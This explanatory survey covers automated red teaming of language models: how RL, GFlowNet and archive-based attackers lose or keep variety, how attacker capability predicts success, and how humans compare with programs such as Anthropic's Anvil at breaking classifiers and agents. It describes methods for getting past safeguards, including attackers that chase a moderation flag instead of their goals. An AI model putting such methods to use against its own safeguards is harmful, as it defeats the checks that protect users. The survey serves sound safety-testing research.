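A gradient method uses a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves, to calculate which changes to an input would make a chosen reply more likely. It therefore works directly only on models whose parameters the attacker can read. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, note that attacks found this way on open models sometimes work on commercial ones too. But the attacks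 often don't resemble anything a real user would write, so they are better for testing a model's limits than for predicting what users will do.

An attacker language model can search by reading its earlier attempts, along with the target's replies and the scores, and writing a new version. This requires only the access an ordinary user has. Reinforcement learning also needs only the target's replies, but it changes the attacker's parameters to make rewarded attacks more likely, which can take a great many attempts.

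### Why rewarding success narrows the search

Suppose a program can use two attack methods, one that works 60% of the time and another that works 50%. If it uses the better method for a share *q* of its attempts, its average success rate is 0.5 + 0.1*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. The two methods may exploit different weaknesses, and a developer would want to know about both, but a program rewarded only for success does best by dropping the weaker one. If both methods worked 60% of the time, every mix would earn the same reward, so the reward would not lead the program back to a method it had stopped using.

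A popular form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimisation, works in a similar way. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal. Each attack earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and then gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (own reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the four successes more likely and the 12 failures less likely. These advantages do not depend on whether the four successes are all alike. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, so training does not push the attacker to try anything else.

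In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how much variety an attacker model's attacks lost during training. The attacker trained against a smaller model that was itself learning to refuse the attacks. Tava converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and calculated the average distance between attacks with the same goal. Over three runs of 36,864 training attacks each, this distance fell by 37% to 39%, while the share of test goals on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. The attacks also got longer, which tends to make embeddings more alike. Among attacks of similar length, the distance fell by about 30%.

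An attacker can apparently narrow even when its target isn't learning to block its other methods. Tava (2026) tested this in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* by also training an attacker against a target that never changed. This attacker narrowed sooner, keeping only 50% of its original variety after 12 training updates, compared with 89% for an attacker facing a changing target. After 24 updates, the two had kept 52% and 55%. Tava ran each version only once, and the two attackers already differed after their second update, before either target had changed, so the difference in timing may be partly due to chance.

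Near the end of training against the changing target, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with that opening succeeded about 62% of the time, and other attacks about 52%. The attacker had largely given up methods that still worked about half the time for one that worked slightly more often, as in the example of the two methods. Tava suggests the reward is the likely cause but includes no test of a different reward, so this remains unproven.

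The attacks shared very few three-word sequences at the start, and this hardly changed as their meanings converged. A measure of wording would therefore have missed the convergence. The diversity score in the persona experiments also measured wording, so it could have the same weakness.

### Paying for new attacks and new goals

One remedy is to reward novelty as well as success. Beutel and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, had their attacker make several attempts in a row at each goal. In simplified form, the reward for each later attempt was:

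reward = success score × (1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

A near-copy with a success score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 earns 0.045, while a more original attack with a success score of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4 earns 0.30.

An attacker can exploit this rule by padding an old attack with irrelevant text, so the researchers penalised length. It can also reuse a tactic on a new topic, so they removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal and compared only what remained, which they called style.

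Their other remedy was to generate the goals separately. A language model is good at listing varied goals for an attacker, even if it can't achieve them. For the jailbreak tests, the researchers had a model turn requests from an Anthropic dataset into thousands of goals, each with its own question for the judge. The attacker then trained on this list, so it couldn't keep pursuing one easy goal.

The table gives results for attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, both long out of date. Higher diversity scores mean the attacks' embeddings were less alike.

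| Attacker | Diversity | Diversity of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded mainly for success | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| An earlier novelty reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals and novelty of style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The attacker rewarded mainly for success sent almost the same attack every time, while the untrained one produced varied attacks that hardly ever worked. The full method fell between the two. But diversity scores can overstate how varied attacks are. Attacks produced with the earlier novelty reward scored higher for diversity but looked fairly uniform to the researchers.

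The success rates also count any reply that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks had achieved their assigned goals, success fell to 15% with separate goals alone and 3% for the attackers that made several attempts. These attackers had largely ignored their goals and looked for anything the moderation tool would flag. An organiser who gives a program a list of 5,000 goals therefore can't assume that it has tested all 5,000. In separate tests of prompt injection, success was measured only by the assigned goal. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, and its attacks were almost as varied as those of the untrained model.

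Later work has found these remedies unreliable. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards for differing from past attacks encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues tried two recent techniques for preventing the loss of variety, and neither solved the problem.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

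Another approach is to train the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If three methods earn rewards of 6, 3 and 1, it should use them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas an attacker that maximises reward would use only the first.

In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to attack a 4-billion-parameter one. When the attacker had only been trained to imitate example attacks, it succeeded 8% of the time, and the average similarity between its attacks was 0.62. After GFlowNet training and a final stage that reinforced its best attacks, it succeeded 79% of the time and the similarity had fallen to 0.54, though the researchers still considered the attacks too similar. Success and variety can evidently rise together,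 but the study had no attacker trained simply to maximise success, so it can't show how much of the variety came from proportional sampling.

Ozcam and colleagues also trained attackers in Turkish, and their attacks were more repetitive than the English ones. Against a larger version of the target, the English attacks succeeded about as often as before, but the Turkish ones succeeded much less often. The researchers suggest that repetition caused the drop. That would be a practical reason to care about variety, although the larger model may instead have been better defended in Turkish.

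Proportional sampling can't give a share to a method the attacker has never tried. *DiveR-CT* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the attacker has to find a new kind of attack before the reward can encourage it.

### An archive with nine cells

A program can also keep its attempts varied by storing them in an archive. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the standard method, MAP-Elites, which sorts attempts into the cells of a grid and keeps the best one in each. The program picks a stored attempt at random, changes it, scores the result and assigns it to a cell. It stores the new attempt if that cell is empty or the new attempt scores higher than the one already there.

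Suppose a red team wants to find sums that a chatbot gets wrong. It sorts questions by type of sum and by how they are written, and asks each one ten times. Each cell below shows how many of the ten answers were wrong for the best question found so far in that category.

| | In figures | In words | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Percentages | 3 | empty | 9 |
| Dates | 5 | 6 | 7 |

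If a new story about dates got eight wrong answers, it would replace the one that got seven. A percentage question in words would fill the empty cell even if it got only one wrong answer. A program that kept only its best question would reject both, because neither beats the percentage story that got nine.

The archive can still lose important finds. Suppose the stored percentage story works because the chatbot rounds badly. The archive would discard a new percentage story with eight wrong answers, even if that story worked because the chatbot can't ignore an irrelevant number. The archive can also fill three cells with the same weakness, if all three stories work because of irrelevant numbers.

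The axes also leave out some variables, such as language. If the chatbot is much worse at sums in Khmer, nothing in this grid steers the program towards testing for that. The archive has filled eight of its nine cells, but this 89% coverage measures only the combinations the team thought of.

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges the same limits in a five-by-five grid for testing models that grade reasoning. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) tracks how an archive fills over 15,000 rounds per target, which shows when the search stops finding new cells. It may stop finding them because it has filled every cell it can reach, even if the target has other weaknesses.

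Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 program, brought this method to language models. Choosing the axes takes human judgement, and choosing the starting material can too. *DiveR-CT* points out that earlier archive-based work began with attacks that people had selected. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels its cells by strategy and encoding so that people can understand the results, but this shrinks the search space. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids a fixed grid by grouping attacks with similar text. This removes the need to choose axes, but the quality of the groups then depends on how well similarity is measured.

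### Can a program find its own methods?

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adds attacks to its own library. One part searches recent research papers for attacks, proposes variations and combinations, and writes the code. Another part chooses attacks for each goal, using a record of what has worked before. The library began with four human-made attacks, and the program added eight.

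On 240 goals from HarmBench, the program succeeded 82% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B and 28% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper calls it the only method with more than trivial success against Claude, but its results table lists 14% for a single jailbreak written by a human expert. On GPT-4o, another automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the program.

The researchers also tested the two halves of the library separately on Llama.

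| Library | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full library | 82% (86% in the paper's text) |
| Only the attacks the program proposed | 78% |
| Only the four human-made attacks | 75% |

The 82% matches the paper's main results, so the 86% is probably a mistake. The gap between the program's attacks and the human-made ones is only three percentage points, or about seven goals if this test used the same 240, which could easily be chance. The test also doesn't cleanly compare human and machine ideas, because several of the eight attacks were invented by people and the program found them in published papers and implemented them. A program that can do this is still useful, because it could save a red team from keeping up with the research.

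A method enters the library only if it succeeds on at least 30% of a set of test goals. This keeps out code that doesn't work, but it could also exclude a method that rarely succeeds yet reaches goals no other method can. Chloe, who broke the invented system in one of 25 attempts, would not have met this threshold.

The evidence on variety is weaker. Zhou and colleagues plotted embeddings of successful attacks from three categories of harm, and judged that the program's attacks were about as varied as a set of prompts written by people. They don't give a number for this, and two attacks far apart on such a plot may still exploit the same weakness.

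*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* tests whether an attacker can handle goals it wasn't trained on. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model on a range of goals described in ordinary language. Training raised its success rate from 34% to 85% on those goals, but only from 21% to 29% on new kinds of goal. Most of what it learned evidently didn't carry over, although the comparison is inexact because an automated judge graded the familiar goals and separate detectors graded the new ones.

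The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained models, as measured by average cosine similarity, or how closely embeddings match. Adding a reward for variety improved both variety and success on new goals in one run, but in another the training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. The researchers ran each version only once, so they can't say how often training would collapse.

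### Do stronger models make better attackers?

The attacker's skill also depends on the model it uses. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They trained 22 open models to stop refusing harmful requests, then used each one to run four existing search programs. In each pair, the attacker pursued 50 goals with up to 25 attempts per goal, and the researchers kept the result of the most successful program.

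They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Models with higher scores were better attackers. The correlation was above 0.88 according to the paper's introduction and above 0.84 according to its results section, which is strong either way. Success also depended on the gap between attacker and target:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

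logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), and 1.73 and −0.79 describe the median trend across targets. The best attacker in the study scored about 62%. On this trend, an attacker with that score would achieve 68% of goals against a target that scores 40%, 31% against an equally capable target, and 5% against a target that scores 85%.

A better judge inside the search loop helped the program pick its single best attack but hardly changed how many goals the program reached in 25 attempts. Attackers' success was more closely related to their multiple-choice test scores in social sciences than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion matters, but the test doesn't measure it directly.

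How well a target resists attack depends on more than its capability. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of intensive safety training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. More recent results also suggest that safeguards matter a great deal. For example, FAR.AI could jailbreak some leading models cheaply but not others.

Training can also make a weak model a strong attacker. Beutel and colleagues' attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, yet they often succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo. In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to attack effectively, and found that models without safety training weren't automatically good attackers. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not capture such gains, since it measures general knowledge. They add that attackers trained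 against one target have often done poorly against newer ones.

The study's targets all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact curve may not fit today's models. The test is also less informative near its ceiling. On the logit scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is larger than a rise from 50% to 65%, so a few badly written questions could noticeably change a prediction about two leading models. The general pattern probably still holds for attackers without special training. If so, a developer testing its best model should use an attacker of similar strength, perhaps a version of the same model that doesn't refuse.

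### Do programs built on the same model share blind spots?

Using the target's own model as the attacker could miss some attacks if models built in the same way overlook the same things. Tava's three original runs, in which every attacker started from the same base model, hint at this. By the end, the attackers relied on different tactics. Hypothetical framing produced 79% of successes in one run but 32% in another, where three other tactics were also common. Yet in all three runs, role play produced at most 9.3% of successes, and disguised wording and false claims of authority each produced less than 3%.

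Separate runs may therefore neglect the same tactics even when they favour different ones. It's also possible that the neglected tactics didn't work on this target, which was the same base model in every run. Role play worked well at DEF CON in 2023, but that was against other models.

Automated attack programs may share a judge, starting examples or the published papers they draw on, as well as a base model. AutoRedTeamer uses one language model for every part except writing code, and the paper warns that this model's biases limit the attacks it can produce. Even different methods can fail against the same defence, as the six automated attacks that Li and colleagues combined did against DERTA.

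Panfilov and colleagues' experiment could provide a better test. Their attackers came from five model families and tried the same 50 goals on the same targets. The paper analyses how many goals each attacker reached, but with records of which goals each one missed, researchers could compare pairs of attackers with similar success rates. If two attackers from the same family tend to miss the same goals more often than two from different families, their miss rates will have a larger covariance. In that case, a red team would do better to mix families than to run one model many times.

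Mixing model families may not be enough if all language models overlook some of the same methods. According to Panfilov and colleagues, automated programs don't naturally arrive at some strategies that people have discovered, such as spreading an attack over several turns. People, in turn, often miss the strange but effective inputs that gradient methods produce.

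## Do automated attackers now find more than people?

In 2024 the experienced red teamers in Li and colleagues' study easily beat six programs, but only the people could hold a conversation with the model. Researchers have since compared people with much stronger programs, and the results have been mixed. A crowd beat a search program in 2025, users of a public hacking platform did better with automation than without it, and in 2026 an automated system built by Anthropic outperformed the people in the company's bug bounties.

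Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers can compare two success rates only if both measure the same thing equally well. For human and automated attackers, this means meeting five conditions.

| Both sides need the same | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| Goals | One side may get easier targets |
| Judge | One side's near misses may count as breaks |
| Access | One side may see how close it came |
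| Budget | One side may get more tries |
| Way of combining tries | A group's best result may face an individual's |

### Over 500 people against one program

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but such papers often rely on replaying old attacks or running a general-purpose program with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a search program and an online competition with over 500 entrants.

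Two of the defences are meant to keep an AI agent focused on its user's instructions. Replayed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time. A developer who had tested these defences only with replayed attacks would have badly overestimated them, even though both tests were automated.

People and the search program also attacked 29 of the same scenarios, which allows a direct comparison.

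| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All human entrants combined | 100% |
| Best person who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, within 800 queries | 69% |
| The other two people who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

A crowd gets credit for every scenario that any member breaks, so its perfect score doesn't mean that its members were better than the program. If 500 people each had a 1.3% chance of breaking each scenario, working independently, they would have about a 96% chance of breaking all 29 between them, even though the average person would break fewer than one. The real entrants were probably more skilled than that, and they didn't all try every scenario.

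A fair comparison would set the crowd against many runs of the program. If every run had a 69% chance of breaking each scenario, three independent runs would together break 97% of them. But if the nine scenarios it missed were a blind spot, like the expert's in the earlier example, more runs would not break them.

One run of the program is easier to compare with one person. It broke 20 of the 29 scenarios, while the best person broke about 22, a difference that could easily be luck. Only three people tried all 29, and they were probably among the keenest entrants. The program might therefore have beaten most individuals in the crowd, but the others' results can't confirm this because they didn't try every scenario.

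Counting queries doesn't make the budgets equal either. A person might read a reply, think for ten minutes and send one revised message, while a program might send ten drafts that differ by a few words. People also bring uncounted experience from earlier contests. The program needs a language model to write each draft, and the 800 queries to the target don't include that work. The number of queries is a poor measure of effort, though it helps estimate how much suspicious traffic a developer would have a chance to notice.

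### Users who wrote programs

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a result more favourable to programs. It uses data from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. Over 400 days ending in March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges involving language models, such as extracting protected information. Users could type into a chat window or send messages from a program, and the site supplied sample code. The site checked each solution automatically, using the same test for both approaches.

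Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. The table counts all of one user's work on one challenge as a single try.

| How the user worked on the challenge | User-challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| With automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Partly by hand, partly with automation | 187 | 63.1% |

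Automation had the higher success rate, both overall and on most individual challenges. But people working by hand solved more pairs in total, about 3,000 compared with about 240 for people using automation, because so few users automated anything.

Users chose whether to automate their attacks, so much of the gap could come from who automated and when. Someone who can write an attack program may also know more about language models or care more about winning. A user might also write a program only after a promising start by hand. Users tried an average of about four challenges each, so Mulla and colleagues could have checked whether the same people did better when they automated. Randomly assigning people to one method would be even more convincing.

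Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who was using a program. They divided each user's attempts into sessions. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer messages. A statistical model trained on these clear cases then picked out other sessions for two language models to examine. The statistical model relied most heavily on the number of messages.

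These labels partly determine the result of the comparison. If every message had a 2% chance of success, a session of ten messages would succeed 18% of the time and a session of 100 messages 87% of the time, whoever wrote them. A person whose long session looked automated would therefore raise the measured success rate of automation. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated. They also write that a session counted as automated if either language model flagged it, but GPT-4o alone flagged 881 sessions, more than the final total of 868.

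Still, the ability to make many tries is an advantage of automation. Users spent a median of 42 minutes on challenges they didn't solve and 22 minutes on those they did, so those who failed hadn't simply given up sooner. Automation probably helped, but the 22-point gap isn't a reliable measure of how much.

The researchers worked for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and develops software for automated red teaming, so the company stood to gain from this conclusion. Two of Nasr's colleagues worked for HackAPrompt, which organises competitions for human attackers, so commercial interests can also favour people. A developer choosing between people and programs should probably give more weight to how each study made its comparison than to its headline result.

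### Anthropic's program against its bug bounties

In the most recent large comparison, Anthropic tested its own safeguards. It reported in an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the people who took part in bug bounties from April 20 to September 11. Both attacked the classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping with biological weapons. The system attempted the bounties' eight questions against three generations of classifiers, making 24 combinations. It found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other.

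Anthropic published more detail in November. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), the system is called Anvil and runs many separate copies of Claude in parallel. Each copy adapts its attacks to the target's replies, and researchers can give it strategies to start from. Anthropic also compared Anvil with outside experts in two areas, cybersecurity and testing whether a model would reveal reasoning that Anthropic normally hides from users.

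| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: most severe jailbreak in each of 24 combinations | Tied in 1 | Won 23, tied in 1 |
| Cyberattacks: combinations of task and model broken | 11 of the 22 tried, or 2 under a stricter rule | 24 of 24 |
| Hidden reasoning: requests before the first substantial leak | About 102,200 | 435 |

In the biological test, both sides had the same questions and classifiers. Comparing each side's best jailbreak can favour the side that makes more attempts, but Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average after the same number of requests. The 23 wins are unlikely to be luck, although the 24 results aren't independent because a method that works on one question or classifier may work on others.

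Anvil's possible access to the classifiers' scores is a greater concern. 智东西 reports that Anthropic's previous automated system lacked tools for probing these scores, which implies that Anvil has such tools. If so, Anvil could see whether a rejected attack had come close to passing and improve it step by step. Outsiders in a bounty would normally see only that the classifier had blocked them and would have to guess what to change.

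Anvil also used a version of Claude without the usual safeguards. When Anthropic turned the attacker's safeguards on, they blocked 97% of its sessions, 85% of them at the first request. The comparison therefore measures what a developer can find in its own system. An outsider using the public version of Claude would have much more trouble running the same program, though they could try another model.

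Anthropic built Anvil, ran the bounties and judged the results. It also had a reason to want Anvil to win, because it had publicly set a goal of producing more substantial findings than the bounties. Outsiders would need to repeat the test with equal access to settle how large the advantage is.

Despite these reservations, the evidence on success rates has shifted in favour of programs since 2025. Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous system on a similar budget. The UK AI Security Institute's automated technique broke Anthropic's classifiers, which people had fully broken only once in over 3,700 hours of attempts. When a developer already has a list of goals, its best program probably now achieves more of them than a typical group of outside testers would. It may not outperform the best human attackers, especially if they have the same access.

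### When people use programs too

The cybersecurity test shows how much results can depend on what people are allowed to use. The outside experts tried 22 of the 24 combinations and reported breaking 11. Anthropic examined their logs and found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used another model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic counted a break only if the protected model had carried out every step, so it counted two.

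Anthropic's stricter rule makes sense for testing one model's safeguards, but a real attacker could use several models together, and the outcome might be just as harmful. The experts succeeded in 50% of the combinations they tried under their own rule and in 9% under Anthropic's. Anvil met Anthropic's rule in all 24 combinations, so it did better than the experts under either rule, though its lead was much larger under Anthropic's.

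The "human" attackers in the hidden-reasoning test must have used programs too, because they sent about 102,200 requests in just over 27 hours, or roughly 63 a minute. A few people could not have typed that many messages, and the Crucible study would have counted a session at that speed as automated. Anthropic was probably comparing a system that chooses its own attacks with experts who wrote simpler programs to send theirs.

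Anvil's result is more impressive in one respect because the people it beat already had some automation. If every request had the same chance of success on both sides, one side would need at least 235 times as many requests as the other less than 1% of the time. But the exact ratio depends on the timing of just two successes, so Anvil's broader results are better evidence. By the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first substantial leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks that each side eventually found were about equally serious.

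In the Crucible data, users who relied on automation alone solved 76.9% of their challenges, and those who also worked by hand solved 63.1%. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that working by hand lowers the success rate, because people often change methods after the first one fails. Suppose 100 people start a challenge by hand and 45 solve it. Another 40 give up, and 15 write a program, nine of whom succeed. The mixed approach then has a success rate of 60%, even though everyone who used it had already failed by hand. Someone who solves a challenge with their first program never enters the mixed group.

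The mixed users may therefore have faced harder problems, or had more trouble with them, than those who only used programs. To find out whether collaboration helps, an organiser would have to assign similar attackers to work by hand, supervise a program or let it run alone, and give each group the same time and computing resources.

People and programs have already complemented each other in some cases. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with the American and British government institutes that test AI systems. Government red teamers started with a promising but weaker jailbreak and built automated systems that did the repetitive work of turning it into a universal one. Mulla and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, in which people develop strategies and programs explore them thoroughly.

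### Two days or seven weeks

Anvil took 24 to 48 hours to find its jailbreaks in the biological test. In one of the bounties, people searched for more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for just one of the eight questions, and weaker ones for three others.

Those seven weeks included only 430 hours of work, however, about what one and a half full-time employees would do in that time. Nine copies of Claude would do 432 hours of work in 48 hours. Much of Anvil's speed may come from running many copies at once without a break. An organiser could get some of the same benefit by hiring more people for a shorter time, but it would be hard to find enough skilled people at short notice.

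A developer may care more about how soon testing finishes than about the total hours of work. It often has only hours or days to test a model before release, while attackers can spend months on it afterwards. In the cybersecurity test, Anvil took between half an hour and three and a half hours to break each combination for the first time. With a program this fast, a developer can test a safeguard, change it, and test it again before launch.

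People can still be quicker at some problems. Mulla and colleagues found that people working by hand often solved certain creative challenges 5.2 times as fast as those using automation. They measured the time from a user's first message to success, including any breaks, and left out unsolved challenges. People who saw the answer immediately would naturally solve the challenge by hand, while those who got stuck might come back later with a program. The difference may therefore reflect when people turn to automation as much as the speed of either method.

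### What does a break cost?

The number of requests and hours isn't enough to calculate what an automated attacker costs. A developer would also have to include the cost of building the program, running both the attacker and the target, and paying experts to check the results. It could then divide the total by the number of different weaknesses the experts confirmed, so that a thousand copies of one attack would count only once.

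The answer may also depend on how often the developer repeats the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a program costs $20,000 to build and $1,000 per run, while a human exercise costs $15,000 each time. If both find equally useful weaknesses, people are cheaper for one test, at $15,000 against $21,000, but the program is cheaper for two, at $22,000 against $30,000. A company that tests every new version of its classifiers would have a strong reason to automate.

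Anthropic has made repeated tests faster by building a library of 79 sessions, each of which pairs a task with a strategy that worked before. With the library, an evaluation for leaks of hidden reasoning takes three hours instead of about a day, and it still ranks different versions of the safeguards in the same order. Testing with the library can't uncover strategies that nobody has added to it, so some of the time is saved by searching less widely.

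In the cybersecurity tests, most tasks took Anvil 100 to 1,000 messages when the target had no safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 when it had them. At one message a minute, a person would need about 167 hours to send 10,000 messages, so safeguards like these might discourage most people who work by hand. A program could send the same number much faster, so developers who estimate an attacker's effort from human working hours may overestimate how well their safeguards deter someone with a good program.

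An increase in the number of requests an attacker needs can still show that a safeguard has improved. Anvil needed 2,631 requests to get substantial leaks in half its sessions against an early version of the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, and 9,003 against the current version. For Claude Fable 5.1, the number rose from 1,254 to 3,764. Over a similar series of updates, the share of fixed, replayed attacks that got past the safeguards fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. An attacker that could adapt still got through with about three times as many requests, so a developer who looked only at the replayed attacks might have wrongly thought the problem was almost solved.

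The rate at which real users extracted hidden reasoning also fell, from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. This suggests Anvil's results are relevant to real attacks, though Anthropic introduced other protections during the same period and doesn't attribute the whole improvement to Anvil.

### New attacks or better versions of old ones?

Anvil's 23 wins measure severity, and a program could get all 23 by using familiar methods more skilfully. Anthropic therefore sampled the human and automated logs of the biological test, had Claude describe how each attack worked, and grouped the descriptions into 54 strategies.

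| Who used the strategy | Number of strategies | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil's average was higher for 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median 0.65 |

People used a wider range of strategies than Anvil, 48 of the 54 (89%) compared with 36 (67%), but often got less out of them. People had also used most of Anvil's strategies, though its new ones tended to score well. On this evidence, replacing the bounties with Anvil would have produced more severe jailbreaks but lost three times as many strategies as it added.

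The counts are rough. A strategy found only in the human sample may appear in the rest of Anvil's logs, and either sample could easily miss rare strategies. Claude powered the attacker and sorted the attacks, so it might have overlooked differences that a person would notice. Several strategies may also exploit the same weakness.

The 18 human strategies may have scored low because they are weak, in which case Anvil lost little by not using them, or because people didn't have time to develop them fully. Anthropic could find out which by giving them to Anvil as starting points. Anvil scored higher than people on most of the strategies they shared, so it might raise the scores of these 18 too. If it did, the bounties would be worth keeping for their ideas, even when the jailbreaks were mediocre.

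## How much of what different attackers find is the same thing?

Anthropic's count of 54 strategies depended on how finely Claude sorted the attacks. The proportion of strategies that people and Anvil shared would probably have been smaller with finer groups and larger with broader ones. Measuring how much two attackers' findings overlap requires deciding when two breaks are the same.

### Five ways to count 1,000 breaks

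Suppose a red team attacks an email assistant and records 1,000 breaks. The table uses invented numbers to show how many distinct findings the team might report under each of five counting rules.

| Two breaks are the same if | Distinct findings | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Their texts are identical | 640 | 36% |
| Their wording is similar | 90 | 91% |
| They cause the same harm | 12 | 98.8% |
| They use the same tactic | 7 | 99.3% |
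| One fix stops both | 3 | 99.7% |

A computer can easily match identical texts, but exact matching treats two texts as different even if only a comma has changed. Nasr and colleagues warn that many entries in open competitions may come from people who submit repeatedly, possibly with a script. If those people made small edits each time, exact matching would count their entries as different.

Grouping breaks by harm shows what an attacker could achieve, such as stealing money or leaking a message. Grouping by tactic is more useful for choosing examples to train the assistant on. A developer may care most about how many fixes are needed, but can only find out by trying each fix and replaying the breaks.

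One fix can also stop some of the breaks in several of the other groups without stopping the rest. If the assistant asked its user to confirm every payment, most attempts to steal money would fail whatever their tactic, but attackers could still use the same tactics to leak messages. The number of weaknesses also depends on how drastic the fix is. Switching the assistant off would stop all 1,000 breaks, so they would count as a single weakness.

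Some researchers combine rules. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes an automated attacker that searches over combinations of a consequence, a method and an environment. Damianakis and Psounis report in *AutoPI* (2026) that a version that only built on earlier successes had a higher success rate than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found 24 distinct combinations while the other found 81. A team that looked only at success rates would have picked the version that found less than a third as many combinations. But one method with two consequences counts as two combinations, so the 81 may involve far fewer methods.

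### Why similar wording can mislead

Suppose the team measures how similar two attack emails are by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words across both, and counts them as one finding if the score is at least 0.8. Two emails each contain 50 distinct words and pretend to come from the user's boss, but one is about an invoice and the other about a hotel booking. They share five words, so their similarity is 5/95, or about 0.05. The team records two findings, although both emails exploit the assistant's trust in someone who claims authority.

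Suppose two emails about the same invoice share 45 of their 50 words. One pretends to come from the boss, while the other imitates the formatting of the assistant's own instructions. Their similarity is 45/55, or 0.82, so the team merges them, although a fix for one might not stop the other.

Embeddings compare meaning instead of words, but they have a similar problem because much of a text's meaning is its topic. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, present PIAtlas, which classifies prompt injections by how the attacker builds the text, whatever its topic or goal. They tested whether embeddings alone could recover these groups. When they instructed the embedding model to represent how a text was built, the agreement between its clusters and their labels was about halfway between chance and perfect, and it was clearly lower without the instruction. Sorting by tactic therefore still requires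 a person or a model to read the attacks. Even then, the groups overlap, because the typical template in their data combines three techniques.

### 8,648 breaks in one competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan competition in late 2025, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. Entrants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios where the model worked as an agent that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. They controlled part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. They had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep its final reply from revealing the attack. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

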